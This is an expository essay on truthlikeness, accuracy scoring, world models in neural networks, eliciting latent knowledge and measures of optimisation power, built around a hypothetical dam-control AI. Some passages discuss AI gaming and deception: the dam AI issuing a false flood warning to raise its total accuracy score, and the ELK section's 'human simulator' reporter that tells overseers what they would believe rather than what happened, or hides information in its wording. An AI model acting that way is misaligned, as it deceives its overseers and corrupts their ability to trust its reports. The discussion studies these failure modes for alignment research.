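A score might avoid counting truths by measuring how far a whole theory is from the truth, but the philosopher David Miller argued in the 1970s that such distances depend on the vocabulary used to describe the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives his example of a weather report that says only whether it is hot, rainy and windy. Suppose today it is all three. The natural measure of a report's distance from the truth is the number of mistakes it contains.

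People could describe the weather with different words. They could call it "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Together with "hot", these words can express every report the original words can. Today is hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

| Report | In the first vocabulary | Mistakes | In the second vocabulary | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
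| A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| B | not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| C | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although each report describes the same weather in both columns. Neither vocabulary has logical priority. Speakers of the first language can object that "minnesotan" is a compound idea, but speakers of the second could likewise define "rainy" as "hot and minnesotan, or neither".

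One reply is that nature decides which language to use, because "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real divisions in the world and the other words are artificial. Scientists would then have to discover which properties are real before anyone could measure distances. A second reply denies that the two languages express the same propositions, because a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the uncomfortable result that two groups of researchers with the same evidence could reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* takes a third route, translating every theory into the basic concepts of one chosen system before measuring. Report A is then one third of the maximum distance from the truth. This gives a definite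 answer, but only after someone has chosen the system.

The appeal to natural properties is weaker when both vocabularies are natural. Suppose that 100 cubic metres of water a second enter the reservoir and 100 leave it, so the net change is zero. Forecaster A predicts 110 in and 110 out, and forecaster B predicts 105 in and 95 out. B is better when scored on inflow and outflow, with errors of 5 and 5 against A's 10 and 10, but A is better when scored on inflow and net change, with errors of 10 and 0 against B's 5 and 10. Each pair of quantities determines the other, and an engineer might use either. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, explains Miller's result that many comparisons between two false numerical theories can be reversed by redescribing the quantities.

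The log score largely avoids this problem. Both weather languages distinguish the same eight complete states of the weather, so a forecaster gives the actual state the same probability in either language and gets the same log loss. Someone still has to decide that the report should cover wind and leave out trout, but after that the choice of vocabulary doesn't affect the score.

The log score depends only on the probability given to the true answer, so it gives no credit for near misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with the Brier score with equal weights. When there are eight planets, being certain that there are nine gets the same score as being certain that there are nine billion. Asking "are there more than eight?", "more than nine?" and so on fixes this case, because someone who believes there are nine billion gets far more of these questions wrong,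 but it builds the idea of closeness into the choice of questions. The entry also reports an argument by Graham Oddie that, on weak assumptions, no proper score can always favour moving probability closer to the truth.

*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum, 2010) argues that dependence on language affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because evidence alone doesn't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. If Titelbaum is right, the second premise is well supported, because the authority could not learn which description of the river to score by observing it more.

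### Giving up one truth for many

*Accuracy-first epistemology* tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy. Its leading defenders are the philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* states its starting assumption that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value for a *credence*, or degree of belief.

The programme's best-known argument concerns credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose the dam AI gives a 50% chance that the river will be high tomorrow and a 25% chance that it won't. Its total Brier loss on the two statements is 0.3125 if the river is high and 0.8125 if it isn't. Credences of 62.5% and 37.5% would have lost less in both cases, 0.28125 and 0.78125. Joyce proved a similar result for any credences that break the laws of probability. Fitelson applied Miller's trick to this same pair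 of credences and found a redescription under which the incoherent ones score better. In *The value of truth* (2015), a reply to a related objection from Colin Howson, Joyce restated the argument so that it doesn't depend on coding "true" as 1 and "false" as 0.

Adding up accuracy across questions creates a harder problem for the programme. The philosopher Richard Fumerton imagined a scientist, an atheist with good reasons for that view, who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is too bad a liar to fake belief, but would learn a great many truths with the grant. Suppose the atheism is correct, and the research would take 100 yes-or-no questions from a 50% guess to a well-calibrated 90%. The expected Brier loss on those questions would fall from 25 to 9, while becoming certain that God exists would add at most 1 to the total. A system that maximises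 total accuracy would therefore adopt the false belief if it could.

Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that this is the wrong result and that the theory's structure is at fault. Theories that derive what one should do from which outcomes are good nearly always allow one good to be sacrificed for others. In ethics this may mean harming one person to help five. In epistemology it means believing something against the evidence because of what the belief will bring. Berker observes that even philosophers who base epistemology on the goal of truth reject some of these exchanges, and he concludes that they should give up the approach. Giving more weight to the question about God wouldn't answer him, because it would only raise the number of other truths needed to outweigh the false belief.

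Hilary Greaves sharpened the problem in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), with cases in which a belief is connected to the facts it is about, or to other facts. In the first case, Alice's boss likes people who lack confidence, so if her credence in being promoted is $x$, her chance of promotion is $1-x$. Her expected Brier loss is $3x^2-3x+1$, which is lowest at $x=1/2$. This is also the only credence that matches the chance it produces, so maximising accuracy gives a sensible answer here.

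In the second case, Bob is about to jump a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence $x$. His expected loss is $x(1-x)$, which is zero if he is certain of success or certain of failure. If he cared only about maximising accuracy, he would adopt one of these two beliefs but have no reason to prefer the one that lets him live.

In the third case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Another $n$ children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is $q$, each of the others will come out with probability $1-q/2$. With the best forecasts about the others, her expected loss is

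$$(1-q)^2+n\,\frac q2\left(1-\frac q2\right).$$

With ten children in the summerhouse, she gets an inaccuracy penalty of 2.5 if she believes there is a child in front of her, because she can then do no better than assign a probability of 50% to each of the ten. If she is certain that no child is in front of her, the penalty is 1. An agent that maximises accuracy will therefore deny that the child it plainly sees is there whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children.

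The fourth case has the same arithmetic but a different causal order. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague predicts people very reliably and may already have scrambled some files. He is more likely to have done so the more strongly Charlie will believe he is guilty. A maximiser that treats its own belief as evidence about the files will believe he is innocent if there are enough files. A maximiser that considers only what its belief causes will stick to the evidence, since the files are already either scrambled or not.

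An AI could face the scientist's choice without having any control over its beliefs. Suppose the authority scores the dam AI on its total accuracy over ten years. The AI could raise its score by publishing one false flood warning if the alarmed authority then bought forty new gauges that improved all the AI's later forecasts. The authority could prevent this by scoring each forecast only against its own outcome, on questions fixed beforehand, but then the AI would get no credit for honestly recommending the gauges either. A score that rewards a system for gathering information has to include later accuracy, so it can also reward a false forecast that makes later ones more accurate.

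### Equal weight, simplicity and depth

The effect of equal weights depends on how someone divides up the subject, so they aren't neutral. If the authority asks for the river's height at the bridge and the number of trout in each of 99 pools, equal weights give trout 99% of the total. A language model's pretraining loss weights every token equally. In effect, each subject counts in proportion to its share of the training text, and a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name counts as much as the digit that sets a floodgate's limit.

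Another option is to give more weight to questions with simpler descriptions. If the shortest computer program that specifies a question is $K$ bits long, the question might get a weight of $2^{-K}$. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence weights environments in a similar way. The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another. Even so, a 20-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Simplicity is also a poor guide to importance. For example, "Is the number of blades of grass odd?" is shorter than most questions a flood engineer asks.

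Explanatory depth looks better, because a theory of how stars form explains many facts and the distance between two grains of sand explains almost none. Joyce used a similar idea to defend scores that ignore closeness to the truth. Kepler's belief that the earth's orbit is an ellipse and Copernicus's belief that it is made of circles were both strictly false, but Kepler's supported more true beliefs about other things, such as how the earth's distance from the sun varies with the seasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oddie has shown that counting these further truths does not always give the right ranking. Measuring depth also requires weighting the facts explained, because a theory of grass growth would be very deep if every blade of grass counted.

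### Usefulness for decisions

The remaining candidate is to weight a truth by how much it improves decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it rationally, a result Frank Ramsey had anticipated.

Let $P(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of action $a$ in that state. If the agent chooses now, the best it can expect is

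$$V_0=\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Suppose it can first make an observation with possible results $e$. It will then choose the best action for whichever result it sees, so it expects

$$V_1=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s).$$

Let $a^*$ be the best action without the observation. After any result, the agent can still choose $a^*$, so the maximum is at least as large as the expected utility of $a^*$. Therefore

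$$V_1\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a^*,s)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a^*,s)=V_0 .$$

The middle step holds because $\sum_e P(e)P(s\mid e)=P(s)$. The two values are equal if $a^*$ remains a best choice after every possible result. If some result with positive probability would make another action strictly better, the information has positive value.

Suppose a household faces a 30% chance of a flood that would do \$10,000 of damage. Sandbags cost \$2,000 and prevent all of it. Without further information, the household should buy them, since doing nothing has an expected cost of \$3,000. But suppose the household can first check a gauge upstream, which reads high before 90% of floods and on 20% of other days. There is a 41% chance of a high reading, after which the probability of a flood is 66% and the household should buy the sandbags. After a low reading, the probability is 5% and doing nothing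 has an expected cost of \$508. Checking the gauge first lowers the overall expected cost from \$2,000 to \$1,120, so the reading is worth \$880.

A neighbour who can get sandbags for \$400 should buy them whatever the gauge reads, so the same reading is worth nothing to that neighbour. Neither household would gain anything by learning how many blades of grass are on its lawn.

The theorem has several conditions:

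- The information must be free, including in time. A reading that arrives after the shop has closed may cost more than it is worth.
- The agent must expect to update its probabilities by conditioning on the result, and then to choose the action with the highest expected utility.
- Observing must not change the state, the available actions or their utilities. If an insurer refuses to cover anyone who has checked the gauge, a household may be better off not looking.

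The guarantee also applies to the expected outcome, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. In 3% of cases, the gauge reads low and the flood comes anyway. The household then loses \$10,000 instead of the \$2,000 it would have spent without the gauge.

The proof also works for accuracy. If the "actions" are possible forecasts and the utility is the negative of a proper loss, free information never worsens a forecaster's expected score. But when accuracy is the utility, blades of grass become worth counting again, unless the weights exclude them.

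We can therefore calculate weights from usefulness, but only with a utility function $u$. The farmers and the town want different things from the river, so the same reading can be worth a lot to one and nothing to the other. Anyone who weights truths by usefulness makes the value judgement in $u$, where it is at least easy to see.

Judging truths by their usefulness also gives no weight to knowledge that won't affect any decision. Miller raised this objection to Good's theorem, pointing out that theoretical scientists constantly collect evidence with no decision in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the search for the Higgs boson, which cost billions, and describes it as worthwhile for the knowledge alone. A defender of usefulness can answer that discoveries often have unforeseen applications, but then the weights become guesses about decisions decades away.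 Anyone who would have funded the search with no prospect of an application has to give that knowledge weight apart from its usefulness.

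## Representation: whether the internal model matches the world

A forecasting score covers only the questions somebody asked. The water authority also wants the dam AI to handle new ones, such as what happens if a landslide blocks a tributary. The AI is more likely to do so if it has an accurate *world model*, an internal structure it can use to work out how its surroundings behave. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict their own actions among the things called world models. Before testing for a world model, we need to know what it means for something inside a machine to represent something outside it.

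### What it takes to represent something

No gauge measures how wet the soil above the dam is, but that wetness determines how much of the next storm's rain will run off into the river. Suppose one number inside the AI is always 3 when the soil is dry, 1 when it is damp and 2 when it is soaked. Researchers could train a *probe*, a small separate model that takes the AI's internal numbers as input, to learn this mapping and identify the soil's state perfectly. The AI then represents the soil's state in the weakest sense, which is that the information can be read out of its internal numbers.

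In a stronger sense, an internal model matches the world only if its states relate to each other as the world's states do. If the AI represents dry soil as 1, damp soil as 2 and soaked soil as 3, then a higher number always means wetter soil, and when a day's rain makes the soil wetter, the number rises too. The AI could then extend the pattern to soil wetter than any in its records, which it would have no way to do if the numbers were assigned in a scrambled order.

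The AI might not use a well-ordered number at all, and might base its forecasts on yesterday's river height instead. An engineer can test this by changing the number from 1 to 3 on a dry day and leaving everything else alone. If the forecast for tomorrow's storm rises by as much as it would over soaked soil, the AI is using the number as its estimate of wetness. That result shows causal use, which a probe can't show, but it doesn't guarantee matching structure, because the AI could also forecast from the scrambled code by using an equally scrambled table.

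A probe can also mislead by doing the calculation itself. For example, a list of the last thirty days' rainfall contains most of the information needed to estimate soil wetness, so a powerful probe could estimate wetness from a system that only stores the list. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the system, the probe or both.

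### Good orbits, bad physics

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a system's internal model matches the world. As *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, two representations can match on all the observed data and still differ on what happens when someone intervenes. Prediction can also succeed without a deeper model. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to explain the motion and to solve other problems.

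In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

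The researchers tested how the network generalises from very little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the *state*, which determines how the bodies move from then on. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network further on each. Many functions fit 100 data points, so there is no single correct way to extend them, but a network that relies on the Newtonian state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

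The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. It returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. For a simple model that was given the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

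A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues largely allowed for this by giving the network the force at two points on each test orbit, after which only the distance varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still failed. In a small experiment, three language models from mid-2025 also mostly did badly at filling in unlabelled force values from a few examples, although their training data surely covered Newton's law.

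The results for the board game Othello are more mixed. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained such networks to draw the board, the drawings often had pieces wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, so the networks had kept roughly as much of the board as they needed for the next move. Training on game records still helped with another task. A transformer that had trained on them first could judge which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. So these networks had a partial and uneven model of the board.

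### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. They define this world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be rational in any deeper sense, but on every such goal its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

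$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The estimate comes from the bets the agent chooses, so it doesn't require looking inside the agent. Suppose that opening the spillway when the reservoir is full floods the lower meadow 30% of the time. The agent must refill the reservoir and open the spillway 100 times, and it can aim for either at most $r$ floods or more than $r$. It can't influence the count, so it should choose the likelier outcome. If $r$ is 10, it should choose "more than", and if $r$ is 50, "at most". A perfect agent switches when $r$ is about 30, which shows that it has learned the 30% chance.

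If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the bound limits its error on the 30% chance to 9 percentage points. With the same success rate on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.9 points. So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are the exception, since the 101-step agent's error on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dam failure could be six times the probability itself.

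The result also does not hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately. To get the best outcome in the next hour, a controller needs to know which gate setting is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. They contrast their theorem with the influential "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that every good controller models what it controls. In their view, it shows only that a good controller acts deterministically, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

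In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their environment. The original theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model when it plans.

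This is compatible with what Vafa and colleagues found, because the theorem takes the list of states as given and concerns how one state leads to the next. If the states are the planets' recent positions, the orbital network has an excellent world model. But it lacks a description in terms of masses, distances and velocities, which would have carried over to questions about force.

Transition probabilities leave out some causes as well. If the soil and a stream always change within the same hour, the probabilities may not show whether the soil feeds the stream or the stream wets the soil. An agent doesn't need to know which is true to pursue any goal in the valley as it is, but it would if someone diverted the stream.

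### Do networks converge on the same picture?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. They compared which items different networks represent as similar. If an image network places a photograph of a heron near one of a stork, a language model may also place their captions near each other. Better language models matched the image networks more closely in which items they placed together, but the overlap remained low, at about 0.16 out of 1.

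*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) challenges the belief that representations improve as networks grow. It hypothesizes that standard training tends to produce *fractured* representations, which split one concept into disconnected pieces, and *entangled* ones, in which behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. The evidence is a comparison of networks that each draw a single picture. Some evolved through an open-ended process, and others learned to reproduce the same pictures through standard training. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had much more orderly internal representations.

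A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, so this result shows that fracture can happen but not how common it is in large systems. Both hypotheses could also be true, since networks might represent the same things as similar while each computes the similarities in a disorderly way. Even if networks have matching representations, those representations may be inaccurate, because networks trained on the same internet data can learn the same mistakes.

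### When a network sets its own target

Developers can try to train for a good representation instead of testing for one afterwards. A network that has to predict raw sensor data, such as every pixel from a camera over a river, will use much of its capacity on ripples. In Yann LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the network predicts the encoding of one view from the encoding of another, such as the next frame of a video from the current one. The encoding can leave out the ripples, so the network doesn't have to predict them.

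The danger is that the network now produces both the forecast and the thing it forecasts. In the simplest version, with encoder $f$ and successive frames $x$ and $x'$, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

If the encoder gives every frame the same list of numbers $c$, then $L = \lVert c-c\rVert^2 = 0$. This is the lowest possible loss, even though $c$ contains no information about the river. Adding a separate predictor doesn't help, because it can learn to output $c$ too. Researchers call this *complete collapse*. In *dimensional collapse*, the encodings vary, but in too few ways; for instance, all hundred numbers might be copies of the picture's brightness.

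Predicting pixels would prevent collapse, since a constant can't reproduce a changing picture, but it would bring back the ripples. Developers have therefore tried other safeguards. Some push the encodings of unrelated images apart, some force the numbers in the encodings to vary and be uncorrelated, and some take the target from a slowly changing copy of the network. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares this work to Whac-A-Mole. Some safeguards still allow degenerate encodings, some need a lot of computation for large batches of images, and many work only with careful tuning.

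Their own method requires the encodings of a batch of images to spread out in a standard bell curve in every direction. Checking this directly would be hard with hundreds of dimensions, so they use a theorem that two distributions are the same if they look the same along every line. At each training step the method picks random directions and projects the encodings onto them. It then compares each resulting set of numbers $u_1,\dots,u_N$ with a bell curve, using

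$$\int \left|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N e^{itu_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt ,$$

where $w(t)$ gives most weight to values of $t$ near zero. The average inside the bars is a kind of fingerprint of the distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the fingerprint of the bell curve. If the encoder turns every image into zeros, the average is 1 for every $t$. With $w(t)=e^{-t^2/2}$ the integral is then about 0.41, whereas for a large sample from a true bell curve it is close to zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the prediction loss, so a constant encoding no longer gets a perfect score. Random noise doesn't either, because it would satisfy the penalty but make the next frame's encoding unpredictable.

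Balestriero and LeCun chose the bell curve because they proved that, among spreads of the same overall size, it keeps errors lowest for several kinds of simple model that might later use the encodings for unknown tasks. In one experiment, they trained a network this way on unlabeled photographs and then froze it. A simple classifier could name the subject of 79% of the photographs from the encodings alone. The training loss also tracked this accuracy closely, whereas the constant encoder reaches the lowest possible loss even though its representation is the worst possible.

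An encoding can be useful for naming photographs without matching the world's structure. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that it does match under certain conditions. If the river's hidden variables are independent, each follows a bell curve, and each has correlation $\rho$ with its own value one frame later, then the best possible encoding recovers all of them up to a rotation. For example, if the variables are soil wetness $z_1$ and reservoir level $z_2$, the network might store $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, from which a simple probe can recover both.

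The proof works because distortion makes an encoding harder to predict. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a number proportional to soil wetness has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, while the part of an encoding that depends on the square of wetness has a correlation of $0.9^2=0.81$. An encoding that gets half its variance from each has a correlation of 0.855, so its loss is $2(1-0.855)=0.29$, compared with 0.20 for the undistorted encoding.

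Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within a broader class of worlds, the bell curve is the only distribution for which this guarantee holds. The flow of a river that is low on most days and enormous on a few doesn't follow a bell curve, so the best encoding of it may stretch or squeeze the scale. The theorem also assumes that the encoding has exactly as many numbers as the world has hidden variables. With fewer, the objective favours whatever changes most predictably, so a network can avoid collapse and still fail to represent what matters. For example, a small encoder monitoring the dam might keep the slow seasonal change in light and drop a crack that opens suddenly in the wall.

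### Readings and the facts behind them

An AI with an excellent internal model may still not report what that model contains. To predict the silted gauge well, the dam AI has to track both the river and the silt, so its internal state may include the river's true level even though it is scored on predicting the gauge's false reading. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is how to get such a system to report what it has worked out about facts its developers can't observe.

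*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. A good predictor would have to account for the trick, but people watching the video would see only a diamond.

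To address this, developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's model of events into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. When the thief fools the camera and someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. On the simple cases, both give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

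*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves this formally. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that does not favor any of several equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator, however good the feedback was. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward will simulate the evaluator. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out a further difficulty, which is that an advanced AI might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond".

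The theorem does not rule out methods that favour the honest reporter for some reason other than its answers in training. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for such methods and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes but the video stays the same, since a human simulator would give the same answer each time. But a simulator could use the internal state to pick randomly among the stories that fit the video. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. The center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that the proposals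 could fail, not that they usually would.

Reading the answer directly from the activations has a similar problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work that found, without using labels, directions in language models' activations that track whether a statement is true. This suggests that models often contain knowledge they don't express. But a model that predicts people well may also represent what people would believe, and in every case the developers can check, a probe would give the same answer whether it read that representation or the one that tracks truth.

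*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model on judgments of varying quality, tells it how good each evaluator is, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model is meant to learn what changes as evaluators improve and continue the pattern. However, even the best evaluators in training can miss what the camera doesn't record, so the model could extend the pattern towards the truth or towards what a very careful person would conclude from the same video.

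## Control: the power to bring about chosen outcomes

Suppose the water authority reconnects the dam AI to the gates. The AI's knowledge of the river now matters only through its effect on how the AI controls the water, and the authority wants to measure how well the AI achieves the results it aims for. Counting the days without a flood in town would not help much, because most days pass without one whoever sets the gates. That count would also measure only one goal, and the farmers and the town want different things from the river. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of control that work for any goal, or without one.

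### Hitting a small target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring control by the size of the target an agent hits. Rank all $N$ possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then count those at least as good as the outcome $x$ that it achieved. Its *optimisation power*, in bits, is

$$OP(x)=\log_2\frac{N}{\#\{y : y \succeq x\}} .$$

Each extra bit of optimisation power means a target half the size. Suppose the gates can be open or shut in each of the ten hours before a storm, which makes 1,024 possible schedules. If the AI picks the fourth best, its optimisation power is 8 bits, and if it picks the best, 10 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* puts a result that would take a million random tries to match at 19.9 bits.

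The score can change greatly depending on which ranking the formula uses. If the town's favourite schedule is 900th on the farmers' list, the same night's work scores 10 bits by the town's ranking and 0.2 bits by the farmers'.

An observer could try to infer an agent's ranking of outcomes from what it does, but any result is the best possible one under some ranking. If a coin is flipped thirty times, a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence would get credit for 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Naming the desired sequence takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so assuming such a mind doesn't shorten the description. A controller that keeps the river below four metres through fifty storms passes the test, because one short statement of its goal predicts fifty results.

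The score also depends on how we count the outcomes. If the gates can change every half hour instead of every hour, there are about a million schedules. Suppose the best one leaves the gates open all night. Choosing it scores 10 bits with hourly settings and 20 with half-hourly ones, although the same amount of water flows. A float that opened the gates at dusk because the reservoir had passed a mark would also score 20 bits with half-hourly settings.

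*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay from 2023, replaces the count with a *default distribution* $P_0$, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent doesn't act:

$$OP(x)=-\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

The number of schedules no longer matters, but someone now has to specify the default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If shut gates would have kept the town dry in one such storm out of eight, keeping it dry is worth 3 bits. If the authority's human operators would have kept it dry in seven out of eight, it is worth 0.19 bits. One reader commented that choosing the right default is basically the whole problem, since it amounts to knowing which tasks are hard.

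Optimisation power would also be a risky training objective, because it ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. The 2023 essay scores an uncertain action by averaging the bits over its possible results. Suppose a harvest can be failed, good or excellent, worth 0, 9 and 10 to the farmers, and each is equally likely by default. A schedule that guarantees a good harvest scores 0.58 bits. A schedule that gives an even chance of an excellent or a failed harvest scores 0.79 bits on average, although its average value to the farmers is 5 instead of 9. One alternative in the essay is to weight each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, but then anyone can push the score as low as they like by adding an imaginary catastrophe.

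Readers of Yudkowsky's original essay asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. An engineer who controls the dam will score higher than a more intelligent engineer who doesn't. Yudkowsky agreed that the number of bits an agent scores in a single setting does not measure its intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Measuring that requires testing the agent in many settings and deciding how much each one counts.

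### Averaging over every computable world

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter made the range of settings as wide as they could. Their measure covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent isn't told what earns the reward, so it has to learn the goal from the environment. In the weighted sum that defines its score, simple environments count for more:

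$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu ,$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the agent's expected total reward, which never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that predicts 10 will sometimes be wrong, but it will usually be right in a collection of worlds weighted towards short programs.

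Two of their example environments, slightly simplified and each with two actions, show how the sum works. In "alternate", the agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if its action differs from its previous one, so an agent that always switches receives 1 in total. In "slide", the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, which adds up to 1/16 for an agent that always rests. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives $2^{-k}$, with $k$ now the number of that cycle, so an agent that keeps climbing receives 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3.

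This comparison of three agents ignores what they lose while learning. A short-sighted agent always takes the action with the best immediate reward, so it switches correctly in "alternate" but never climbs the slide. A stubborn agent always chooses the second action, which happens to be "climb" in "slide". A planner looks two steps ahead. Suppose that "alternate" takes 5 bits to describe and "slide" takes 7 in one programming language, while in another they take 10 and 3.

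| Agent | Reward in "alternate" | Reward in "slide" | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 1 | 0.063 | 0.0317 | 0.0088 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0.333 | 0.0026 | 0.0417 |
| Planner | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0339 | 0.0426 |

The short-sighted agent beats the stubborn one by a factor of twelve in the first language but loses by a factor of nearly five in the second. The planner comes first in both languages because no other agent here does better than it does in either environment.

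The full measure ranks some familiar agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and plans for the most reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general. For the same reason, the score is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges.

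### When the programming language decides the ranking

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language, or *reference machine*, to matter little, since an interpreter can translate between any two languages. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice can matter arbitrarily much.

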